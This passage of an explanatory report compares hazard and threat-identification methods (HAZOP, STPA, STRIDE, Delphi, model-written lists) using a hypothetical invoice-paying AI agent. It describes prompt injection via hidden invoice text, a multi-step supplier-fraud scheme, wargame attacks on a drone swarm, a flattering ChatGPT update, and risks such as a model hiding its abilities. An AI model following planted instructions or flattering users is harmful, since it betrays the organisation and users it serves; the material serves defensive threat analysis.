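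This is impressive, but the test was lopsided because the STPA team studied the plant after an incident that the HAZOP had missed. The result can't show how often STPA would miss an incident that a HAZOP team would have foreseen. Leveson's account lists eleven kinds of problem that the HAZOP did not adequately consider, including missing feedback and conflicting commands, and none that the STPA missed. She developed STPA, so she is not a neutral judge, although she does say that very few scientific comparisons exist. She also says that many of them have been unfair to STPA because the teams using it were inexperienced.

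The invoice company could run a fairer test. Before the agent goes live, one team would do a HAZOP and an equally experienced team would do an STPA, using the same documents and the same amount of time. A year later, the company would check which team's list included more of the causes of the payments that suppliers disputed.

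## Can structured methods anticipate a deliberate attacker?

Analysts use a guideword study to look for departures from a design, many of which happen by accident, such as a faint decimal point. A fraudster, by contrast, might deliberately wait until the clerk is on holiday. Attackers look for whatever the designers left out, and they can combine several steps that each seem harmless. Security engineers have developed their own structured methods for this problem. In experiments, analysts using these methods found many real threats but also overlooked many, including some on their checklists.

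### An attack made of harmless steps

The HAZOP worksheet for the invoice agent recommended comparing every account number with the supplier record, and phoning the supplier about any change. A patient fraudster could get past both safeguards:

1. The fraudster poses as a supplier and asks the company to update a contact phone number. No money is involved, so an employee makes the change.
2. A month later, the fraudster asks the company to change the supplier's bank account. The clerk phones the number on record, and the fraudster confirms the change.
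3. The fraudster sends copies of the supplier's usual invoices, each for less than $10,000. The account matches the record, so the agent pays.

A HAZOP team might well list a wrong phone number as a deviation, but in that row of the worksheet they would record the consequence as a delay in reaching the supplier. The fraudster makes sure that the wrong number, the new account and the small invoices all occur together. The team would have little reason to ask what happens in that case, because the three would almost never coincide by accident.

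This is a serious objection, but a safeguard that responds to a deviation, whatever its cause, can still stop an attacker. For example, whenever someone changes a supplier's record, the company could send a notice to the supplier's old contact address. The notice would reveal both a fraudulent change and an honest employee's mistake. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue more generally that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so fixing a flaw may prevent both.

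Security also has its own guideword methods, in which analysts consider what an attacker could do to each part of a system. The best known is Microsoft's STRIDE.

### How STRIDE works

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe the technique's four steps. Analysts first draw a data flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that use the system, the processes that handle data, the places that store it, and the flows between them. They then look up which of six categories of threat apply to each element. For each combination of element and category, they go through a catalog of typical threats, arranged as trees, and decide which ones are possible in their system. Finally, they write up the threats.

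The initials of the six categories spell the method's name:

| Category | What the attacker does | Elements to check | Example from the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | Outsiders and users, processes | A fraudster sends an invoice in a supplier's name |
| Tampering | Changes data or software | Processes, stores, flows | Someone alters an account number in the supplier records |
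| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Outsiders and users, processes | The clerk denies approving a payment, and no log shows who did |
| Information disclosure | Obtains private information | Processes, stores, flows | One supplier learns what the company pays another |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Processes, stores, flows | Thousands of junk emails delay the real invoices |
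| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers reserved for others | Processes | Hidden text in an invoice gets the agent to follow a stranger's orders |

A simple diagram of the invoice agent might have three outsiders and users (the supplier, the clerk and the bank), one process (the agent), three stores (the mailbox, the purchase orders and the supplier records) and seven flows. The number of checks is then:

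3 × 2 + 1 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 42

STRIDE produces a third as many checks as the HAZOP's 126 deviations, and every check concerns an attack. It therefore doesn't cover the misread $98.00 repair bill, because nobody intended the error. It is also poorly suited to catching a genuine supplier who bills for goods that never arrived, because the supplier has used its own name, altered nothing and gained no extra privileges.

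Analysts can also apply STRIDE to interactions instead of elements, considering one pair of connected elements at a time, such as the agent sending a payment to the bank. This covers slightly more, but separate checks can still miss a three-step fraud. An attacker needs only one combination that works, and the 42 checks contain 861 possible pairs and 11,480 possible groups of three. Reviewing the groups of three at five minutes each would take more than 950 hours, which no team will do.

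### What student teams found, and what they missed

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE with 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analyzed a newspaper publisher's digital system that had no security controls yet. Each team spent about 25 hours, roughly half of it writing up threats. The average team reported 21 correct threats and five incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. Average precision was 81% and average recall was 36%.

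The low recall is surprising because the reference list came from STRIDE's own catalog, in a book the students had been told to work through. They still missed nearly two thirds of the applicable threats. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting, and suspect that the number of entries overwhelmed the teams. The catalog has as many as 20 entries for denial of service, the category with the most omissions. Spending longer did not seem to help. The students found the steps easy or of normal difficulty, and had little idea how much they had missed.

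One team correctly identified 53 threats and missed only two, while the other nine had an average recall of 29%. A thorough STRIDE analysis is possible, but a company shouldn't assume its own team will produce one.

These figures are weak evidence about how well the method anticipates inventive attackers. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalog, so a student who thought of an entirely new attack would have received a lower precision score. The 36% is closer to coverage than to validity, in the terms Suokas used for safety methods.

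A more encouraging result came from the third year, when the teams wrote security requirements both before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, they assumed that logins would work, never restricted who could delete information, and had no fallback if an access rule failed. Afterward, they asked how customers could tell that the system was genuine, and added second lines of defense such as logs and encryption. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the system.

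Two later experiments compared the element and interaction versions of STRIDE. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018), Tuma and Scandariato had 110 students analyze a home monitoring system. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), Mbaka and Tuma gave the same system to 45 students, who worked in smaller teams and had about half the time.

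| Experiment | Teams | Correct threats per hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1 and 2 | 10 | 1.8 | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by element | 14 | 4.4 | About 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by interaction | 13 | 3.3 | About 60% | 49% |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by element | 12 | 2.5 | 40% | Not measured |
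| Mbaka and Tuma, by interaction | 10 | 3.6 | 43% | Not measured |

Recall, at 62% versus 49%, is the only measure in the table on which the two versions differ significantly in the statistical sense. The interaction version's chart directs analysts to tampering and denial of service less often, and the teams using it found fewer threats of both kinds, although this version is meant to give a wider view. In the replication, the interaction teams were slightly faster and had slightly higher precision, but chance could explain both differences. The results also varied too much to show that the versions perform equally well.

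Precision in the replication was low partly because teams documented their threats poorly. Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as incorrect if the team had not described it, even if it was in the right place and category. One team listed 70 threats, of which seven were counted as correct.

In all three experiments, the students found relatively few repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats. This is partly because STRIDE applies these categories to fewer elements, but Mbaka and Tuma suspect that students also don't understand them well. This matters to designers of AI agents because a STRIDE team would be most likely to consider hidden instructions in an invoice under elevation of privilege.

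Experts may have less of this bias. Tuma and Mbaka (2022) note in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* that experts tend to spread their attention more evenly across the categories. They planned further experiments on whether gender, education and nationality affect the threats people find, and expected little difference in actual performance. The paper is only a plan and contains no results.

Data flow diagrams may matter less than STRIDE's procedure suggests, at least for checking an existing list of threats. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, asked 98 students to tell real threats from invented ones. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, a data flow diagram made no significant difference. The experiment didn't test finding threats,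 and a diagram could still help analysts do that.

STRIDE also has no rule for when analysts should stop. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) point out in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* that threat analysis has no agreed definition of when it is finished. Practitioners recheck the same material to reassure themselves that they have missed nothing important.

### Twenty-seven threats against thirteen

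Studies of students may be a poor guide to how professionals perform. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two small teams of experts at a vehicle manufacturer. Both teams analyzed a mobile app that updates a truck's software. One used ordinary STRIDE, checking each element and ranking the threats at the end. The other used eSTRIDE, an extended version in which analysts first decide which assets matter most, then follow those assets from source to destination and skip categories of threat that don't endanger them.

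The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, but 15 were too vague to judge and only the other 12 were correct. The eSTRIDE team documented 13, all correct. One of the STRIDE team's vague entries read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team described the same threat and gave a specific way it could happen.

The journal version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter* adds a second company, which tests self-driving technology. Its teams knew their system well but had little security experience.

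| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company, correct threats | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| First company, high priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Second company, correct threats | 40 | 32 | 14 |
| Second company, high priority | 6 | 15 | 4 |

The novices' longer lists don't show that they were better than the experts, because the novices analyzed a different system and had more time. The overlap between the two teams' lists at each company is more informative, because capture-recapture can use it to estimate the total number of threats. The estimate is 12 × 13 / 6 = 26 threats at the first company, where the teams found 19 between them, and 40 × 32 / 14, or about 91, at the second, where they found 58. These estimates could be too low if both teams found mainly the obvious threats, or too high because eSTRIDE deliberately skips low-priority parts of the system.

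At both companies, the eSTRIDE team found at least twice as many high-priority threats. Starting from valuable assets is closer to how an attacker works, and following an asset through the system might reveal a fraud that takes several steps. For the invoice agent, a team would follow the account number from the supplier's request to the bank. The team would probably ask who can change the record and how the company checks the change, and those questions would lead to the phone number.

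The evidence for eSTRIDE is thin, though. Each company had one team per method, so the people on the teams could explain some of the difference. The eSTRIDE team at the first company also had an extra member and took 80 minutes longer. At the second company, the eSTRIDE team missed two of the six high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found.

### A wargame against a drone swarm

All these tests compared a list with other lists or with a catalog. Walsh and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, instead ran a wargame in which the defenders faced an opponent. The system was a swarm of surveillance drones guarding a military base, with AI agents and an image-recognition model that allow one person to supervise the whole swarm.

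The defenders used STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA. It follows the same steps from losses to unsafe control actions, then adds a step to identify how an attacker could cause those actions. The attackers used a modified form of the same method. They did not know the system's design, so they inferred the functions any such system would need, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and reporting what it sees. The defenders' system had every function they inferred.

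Both teams identified the same four losses, but the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put sensitive information first. Their hazards were also similar, although the defenders missed the possibility that a drone becomes uncontrollable. The attackers then proposed 21 attacks:

- 20 were relevant to the system.
- The defenders had anticipated 10 and missed 11.
- 10 were at least partly successful.

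The defenders anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks that the attackers proposed, a recall of 48%. The presentation does not break down the successful attacks by whether the defenders had anticipated them. That would have been the most useful result, because anticipating an attack helps only if it leads to a defense that works.

In one scenario, the attackers planned to disguise intruders as friendly troops, but this failed because the defenders had given their own troops identification tags. Another attack succeeded because the defenders had no safeguard against distracting the drones. The drones investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers would create something ambiguous to draw them away from the real intrusion. The drones would be working as designed, much like the equipment in the accidents that led Leveson to develop STPA.

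In a third scenario, the attackers would use a visual pattern to hide people from the image-recognition model. Walsh and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether this would work without practical testing. The game is therefore better evidence of which attacks people can think of than of which attacks would work.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and leads attackers to target the whole system instead of the AI model alone. The list of attacks supports the conclusion about attackers, since it includes draining batteries and overwhelming the human operator with alerts. Whether STPA-Sec helps defenders is harder to judge, because no team defended the drones with STRIDE or with no method at all. Both sides also used the same theory, so they may have shared blind spots that a fraudster, who would not begin by drawing a control structure,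 might not have.

A separate team of attackers can find a lot that a company's defenders missed, even when the defenders followed a structured method. The invoice company could pay someone who had no part in designing the agent to plan ways of stealing from the company, and could then compare those plans with its own list.

### Catalogs of known attacks

STRIDE's categories predate language models, and some researchers have redefined them for AI. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) defines tampering as poisoning a model or its training data, and information disclosure as extracting private data that a model has memorized. These definitions are narrower than the originals, as are the new HAZOP guidewords for AI. An analyst who reads "tampering" as poisoned training data might not think of an altered supplier record.

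Analysts can also keep the original categories and add a catalog of known attacks, such as ATLAS, which is maintained by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. According to *Securing AI Systems* (2025), ATLAS organizes attacks on AI into tactics, which are the attacker's goals, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. OWASP publishes shorter lists, one of ten risks for agents and another of ten risks for applications built on language models. The second list includes malicious prompts, leaks of sensitive information, compromised models from outside suppliers, and agents with too much freedom to act.

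These catalogs work as checklists. A payables manager who has never heard of hidden instructions can read about them and ask whether the invoice agent is vulnerable. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), ATLAS draws on real cases and demonstrations, which makes realistic scenarios easier to design. The review also recommends linking several techniques in sequence and combining them with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Linking techniques partly answers the objection about harmless-looking steps, although someone still has to choose which ones to link.

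*Securing AI Systems* identifies several attacks that researchers had already published but ATLAS did not list, such as stealing a product's prompts and retraining a model for harmful purposes. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) adds cases from the AI Incident Database and the research literature, several of which involved two or more stages. MITRE can add known attacks like these to the catalog, but not attacks that nobody has yet tried or described. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of forward-looking scenarios, and finds gaps in its coverage of systems that coordinate agents. Because agents are new and few past attacks on them are on record, a catalog is likely to be least complete for the systems with which analysts have the least experience.

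Several teams have combined threat categories with catalogs of known attacks. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) starts with a STRIDE analysis of a healthcare assistant and adds attacks from ATLAS and OWASP. It sorts the resulting threats into ordinary cyberattacks, attacks on the model, and manipulation through conversation. It then uses attack–defense trees, which begin with an attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it and the defenses against each. Such a tree can represent a fraud with several steps, but only if an analyst thinks of the steps.

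Fixed categories can also expose gaps in testing. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts 507 types of attack from 932 papers into a grid based on STRIDE and compares the grid with six public benchmarks for attacks on language models. No benchmark tests any of the 27 types that disrupt a service. Denial of service was also the category in which Scandariato's students overlooked the most threats. A company could get a good score for its invoice agent on such benchmarks without learning whether a flood of emails would stop it.

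The closest test to the invoice agent used a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods designed for AI to this system and compared the results with OWASP's list for language-model applications. One uses STRIDE categories, another is organized around attacks on data, models and inputs, and the third is a tool that draws on ATLAS and other catalogs. The methods found noticeably different threats, and all three together gave limited help with software from outside suppliers and with security problems that involve people.

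Some of that gap may come from the scope of the test, which covered only the processes that use a language model and the data going into and out of them. A company could easily choose the same scope for its invoice agent, since the language model is the new part. The company would then examine every PDF the agent reads, but not the employee who updates a supplier's phone number.

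## What do experts overlook when no method guides them?

HAZOP, STPA and STRIDE each give a team a procedure for choosing its next question. Judging by their published documents, the companies that build the most capable AI models have relied largely on experts who work without one. Psychologists have studied what people leave out when they depend on memory and conversation, and how little experts notice these omissions.

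### How AI developers look for risks

In their published safety frameworks, leading AI developers name the dangers they watch for and explain what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. Mylius (2025) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to identify risks, but described no systematic method.

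In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from late 2023, OpenAI promised to keep looking for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk ("unknown-unknowns"). The 2025 version tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify. Dangers that OpenAI understands less well or can't yet test for, such as a model copying itself or hiding its abilities, go into a separate research category. These criteria help a company sort risks that somebody has already thought of, but not find new ones.

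Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular Risk Reports. The first report under the current version of the policy focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". A short list is easier to act on, but outsiders can't tell whether a company rejected a missing risk or never thought of it unless the company also publishes the longer list it started from.

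Governments have begun to ask AI developers to identify risks through a structured process. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to list risks under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights, taking past incidents and similar models into account, then examine where each risk comes from and decide which ones are systemic. They must always count four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They also write scenarios for each systemic risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code's sources of risk include a model's access to tools and the context in which people use it, as well as what the model can do.

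California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but doesn't prescribe a method for finding them. The law defines these risks as certain kinds of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit both sets of rules. The framework has a section on identifying systemic risks, and its risk tiers cover the four dangers that the Code requires companies to consider. Mylius's 2025 finding may therefore no longer hold for every company. The Code's process is more orderly than an open discussion, but it supplies no guidewords, so experts could follow it faithfully and still list only the hazards that occur to them.

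### A diagram with half its branches missing

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice what a list of causes leaves out. They used a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had six branches for specific causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw a version with three of the six specific branches removed.

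Everyone then estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Anyone who noticed the missing causes should have moved those failures to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give these results:

| Readers | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
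| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The last column adds up the shares that people with the full diagram gave to the missing branches and to "other". The students mostly assigned the missing failures to the causes they could see. For example, when the first three branches were removed, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. A short list of threats could similarly make a system look safer than it is.

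The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. This slightly understates the difference. The mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same diagram moved only a sixth, though only 29 mechanics took part. A later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

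People might fail to adjust for causes missing from a diagram because those causes don't come to mind, because they are unsure what each branch covers, or because they trust whoever drew it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. The original instructions had already warned readers that the categories probably didn't cover everything, which should have solved the problem if misplaced trust were the only cause.

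The experiment tested how people read a list, which is what a reviewer does. Suppose the security engineer sends the clerk a list of threats under the headings "forged invoices", "hidden instructions" and "software faults", and asks for comments. The clerk will probably comment on those three and not mention the batch approvals. The engineer would learn more by asking the clerk for threats before showing the list. Standard categories of AI risk could have the same effect on reviewers. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett's warning that such categories reduce blind spots but can seem more complete than they are.

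### What comes to mind first

People tend to judge an event as likely if they can easily remember or imagine examples of it, a tendency psychologists call availability. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge how often Americans died of 41 causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many as stroke, which killed 11 times as many. They generally overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes and asthma.

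News coverage had a similar slant. Two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The participants' estimates correlated closely with the coverage, even after allowing for the true death rates. Slovic and colleagues caution that people's existing worries could also influence what newspapers cover.

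These experiments measured how people estimate frequency, and a list of threats needn't include frequency estimates. But people draw on the same memories to write the list, so they will probably think of vivid threats first and may miss dull ones entirely. If the invoice company holds a workshop the week after a news story about a fraudster who cloned an executive's voice, several people will mention voice cloning. Perhaps nobody will mention bills that the agent pays twice, even if those cost the company a little money every month.

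Memory can also limit how large a loss people consider. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing property on flood plains seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. Similarly, a company whose largest mistaken payment was $9,800 might never consider how it could lose $1 million.

People are also overconfident in their judgments. When participants in a follow-up study gave odds of at least a million to one that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right 90% of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. An expert's assurance that a list is complete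 should therefore count for little without other evidence.

### Where experts' lists have gaps

Slovic and colleagues also collected examples of how experts had overlooked or misjudged paths to disaster. Each has a plausible counterpart at the invoice company:

| What experts overlooked | What happened | Counterpart at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | The clerk misunderstands a warning on the approval screen |
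| The limits of current science | Farmers used the pesticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects | A new version of the model reacts to some invoices in a way nobody has studied |
| How the whole system works | Loss of pressure in the cargo hold of the DC-10 airliner destroyed vital controls | An email outage stops the invoices and also the alerts about unpaid bills |
| Slow, cumulative harm | Coal plants caused acid rain for years before anyone noticed its effects | Small overpayments add up |
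| How people respond to safety measures | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains, so average yearly losses rose | The clerk checks less because the agent checks |
| One event that disables several safeguards | A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems | One person edits both the account and the phone number in a supplier's record |

These cases show that experts make such omissions, but not how often. The experts may also have been using a method, and structured studies tend to miss misunderstandings and interactions too. The flood plains example is particularly useful because it raises the question of how people will behave once they rely on a safeguard, which an ordinary worksheet doesn't include.

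### Talking together and working alone

To catch what one expert overlooks, many companies would have several experts brainstorm together. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularized brainstorming, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. His rules were to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's and criticize nothing.

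To test the claim fairly, researchers compare people brainstorming in a group to the same number of people working alone. They pool the lists from those working alone and count each duplicate idea once. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, found 22 such experiments. In 18, the people working alone produced more ideas. The other four, which all used pairs, showed no difference.

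Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments of their own. In the first, German high school students had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. When the students expected the researchers to assess them individually, groups of four averaged 32 ideas, while four students working alone averaged 84. The students working alone also produced 13 good ideas, compared with three from the groups. An idea counted as good if it was highly original or highly feasible, and at least fairly good on the other measure. The ideas of students working alone were no better on average, and these students produced more good ideas because they produced more ideas overall.

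Groups may produce fewer ideas because their members leave the work to others. In the first experiment, telling students that the researchers would assess them individually raised output, but this explained only 8% of the variation, while whether they worked alone or together explained 83%. Fear of criticism may also contribute. In the second experiment, people working alone averaged about 47 ideas per topic, but only 26 when they thought that judges were listening or that students would later watch a recording. In the third, however, introducing outside judges did not significantly narrow the gap between working alone and working in a group.

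The fourth experiment pointed to a simpler cause, which is that people in a conversation have to take turns. Diehl and Stroebe put participants in separate rooms with lights that showed when somebody else was speaking. These were the average numbers of ideas from four people:

| Condition | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Ordinary group in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing the others | 38 |
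| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to speak at any time | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait to speak roughly halved the number of ideas people produced, even when they couldn't hear one another. The groups had enough time, since they talked for only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in memory, so they don't develop new ones while they wait.

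Later research supports the main result. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, combined earlier studies and found that groups generally produced fewer and worse ideas than people working alone. The loss was greater in larger groups, and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, found that people working alone also had more original ideas. But other people's ideas can stimulate new ones, according to the review *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, and might improve both quantity and quality if nobody has to wait for a turn.

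Diehl and Stroebe's experiments used students and topics of general interest, so nobody in a group had much special knowledge. But the people who list threats to the invoice agent each know different things. If the clerk mentions approving invoices in batches at the end of the month, the security engineer might realize that a fraudster would send a large fake invoice on that day, a threat neither would have written down alone. NOPSEMA's preference for group discussion may therefore be right for hazards that take several people's knowledge to identify, even though groups are a poor way to collect other hazards.

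A company can have people write their lists of hazards alone before they meet, so that nobody has to wait for others to finish speaking. It can then use the overlap between the lists for a capture-recapture estimate of how many hazards everyone missed, which it couldn't do with a single list from a meeting. The same advice applies to a HAZOP, because people still have to take turns speaking when they use its guidewords.

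### What unguided experts can find

Structured methods also miss problems, and experts who are free to talk about anything sometimes notice them. The warfarin clinic, for example, already knew of problems that both structured workshops largely missed. An expert can also question the scope of the study. A HAZOP team studying how the agent copies bank details takes that task as given, while an expert outside the team might ask why the company accepts bank details by email at all.

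Unguided experts can also notice a problem that no test measures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and angry impulses. According to OpenAI, its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release tracked flattery. Some expert testers, who try out new models informally, had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, began withdrawing it within days, and later called the release the wrong decision.

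The testers deserve only partial credit, because they didn't identify flattery as the problem. A vague feeling is easy to overrule when the measurements look good. If a tester of the invoice agent reports that something seems wrong, the company should find out what prompted the feeling before the agent goes live, and add the answer to the list.

Experts can even name threats that have no precedent. In the 1970s, leading researchers in genetic engineering publicly warned that newly created organisms might cause contamination, although no such accident had happened. But the debate that followed shows how availability can distort discussion. Slovic and colleagues quote an account by Rosenberg in which the scariest scenarios got the most publicity and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Leaders in the field soon regretted having raised the subject.

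None of these cases shows how many threats unguided experts usually find. The students whom Scandariato and colleagues studied left basic gaps in the security requirements they wrote before using STRIDE. They were beginners, but the car mechanics show that experienced people can also overlook what is missing.

### Delphi and IDEA

Some methods organize how experts contribute without telling them which parts of a system to examine. The oldest is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A coordinator questions experts separately, usually in writing, and sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers. The experts then revise their answers, and the process repeats at least once. Nobody has to wait for a turn, and junior participants can contradict senior ones anonymously.

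IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first research a question and answer it alone. They then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Finally, each expert gives a private second answer, and the facilitator combines these second answers. IDEA lets experts explain their reasons to one another directly, unlike the usual form of Delphi.

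In 1999, Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi and found that it beat a simple average of separate judgments in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Most of these studies scored forecasts or estimates, so they provide little evidence on whether Delphi makes a list of threats more complete.

AI researchers have also used these methods mainly to quantify known risks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a group led by the nonprofit SaferAI used a Delphi study to estimate how much AI would help attackers in nine types of cyberattack. The researchers had already chosen the attacks and divided them into steps. Koessler and Schuett's 2023 review of techniques for AI companies recommends Delphi for analyzing risks and suggests other methods for identifying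 them.

The invoice company could adapt Delphi to list threats. The clerk, the payables manager and the security engineer would each write down threats alone, and a coordinator would merge them without names. In the second round, the coordinator should ask for threats that aren't on the merged list, because people asked only to comment on that list may overlook what is missing, as with the shortened car diagram. More rounds would help people build on one another's knowledge. But if none of the three knows that a language model may follow instructions hidden in an invoice, that threat will probably not appear in any round.

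## How many of the threats that language models list are real, and how many do they miss?

A language model would probably list instructions hidden in an invoice as a threat, even if nobody at the company had heard of this kind of attack. It can also write dozens of other threats in a minute, some of them nonsense. In published tests, as few as a fifth of the items on model-written lists were valid, and models found anywhere from half to more than nine tenths of the known threats. Much of this variation comes from differences in the prompts and in how researchers counted. The strongest public models of December 2026 are newer than any in these tests.

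### How a model writes the list

The quickest way to get a list of hazards from a language model is to paste in a description of the system and ask for one. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* says that the answers are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace. For example, if the list for the invoice agent includes "data integrity issues", a reviewer can't tell which of the agent's four steps it refers to. Researchers have tried several ways to improve on this.

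One approach is to take the model through a method step by step. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used a series of prompts with worked examples to produce a HAZOP of a portable water plant. Separate steps make it harder for the model to skip a part of the system, and the examples show the model how much detail the user wants.

Another is to supply documents. A model has no information about a company's internal rules unless someone includes them in the prompt, and they may be too long to include in full. Retrieval-augmented generation selects the relevant passages. Software converts each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then adds the passages closest to the question to the prompt. *Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) used retrieval because its analyses followed an Italian military security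 standard that isn't freely available online. In its tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models with retrieval made things up least often. Retrieval can only supply what someone has written down, though, so the clerk's batch approvals would still be missing.

A user can also ask the same question several times and merge the answers. Models generate text partly at random, so each answer may include threats that the others omit. Merging raises recall, but it also collects the false items from every answer.

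To remove false items, some systems have models check one another's work. In *ThreatForest* (2026), several model-based agents write attack trees, and verifiers reject threats to components that the system doesn't have. A check like this would delete a threat to the invoice agent's "customer login page", since there is no such page. A panel of models also scores the results. When a judge from a different model family scored them again, 97.6% of its ratings were within one level of the panel's. This suggests the scores are consistent, but *ThreatForest* acknowledges that both families could share blind spots. A critic can also spot a false item on the list more easily than a threat that is missing from it.

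Each added layer can fail too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool with a validator, a voting system and a gate that controls which reports go out. The tool's hazards include emailing a report while validation errors are unresolved and failing to log a request to the model.

### How many of the listed items are valid?

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini the same plant diagram and prompt. Each model wrote HAZOP worksheets with no human help. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

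Both figures can be right because similarity scores generally reward shared vocabulary, and any two worksheets about one plant will use many of the same words. Suppose that an expert and a model each write a row about the invoice agent:

- Expert: "The agent pays twice because the clerk has already paid the invoice through the bank's website."
- Model: "The agent pays twice because the clerk has already refused the invoice on the approval screen."

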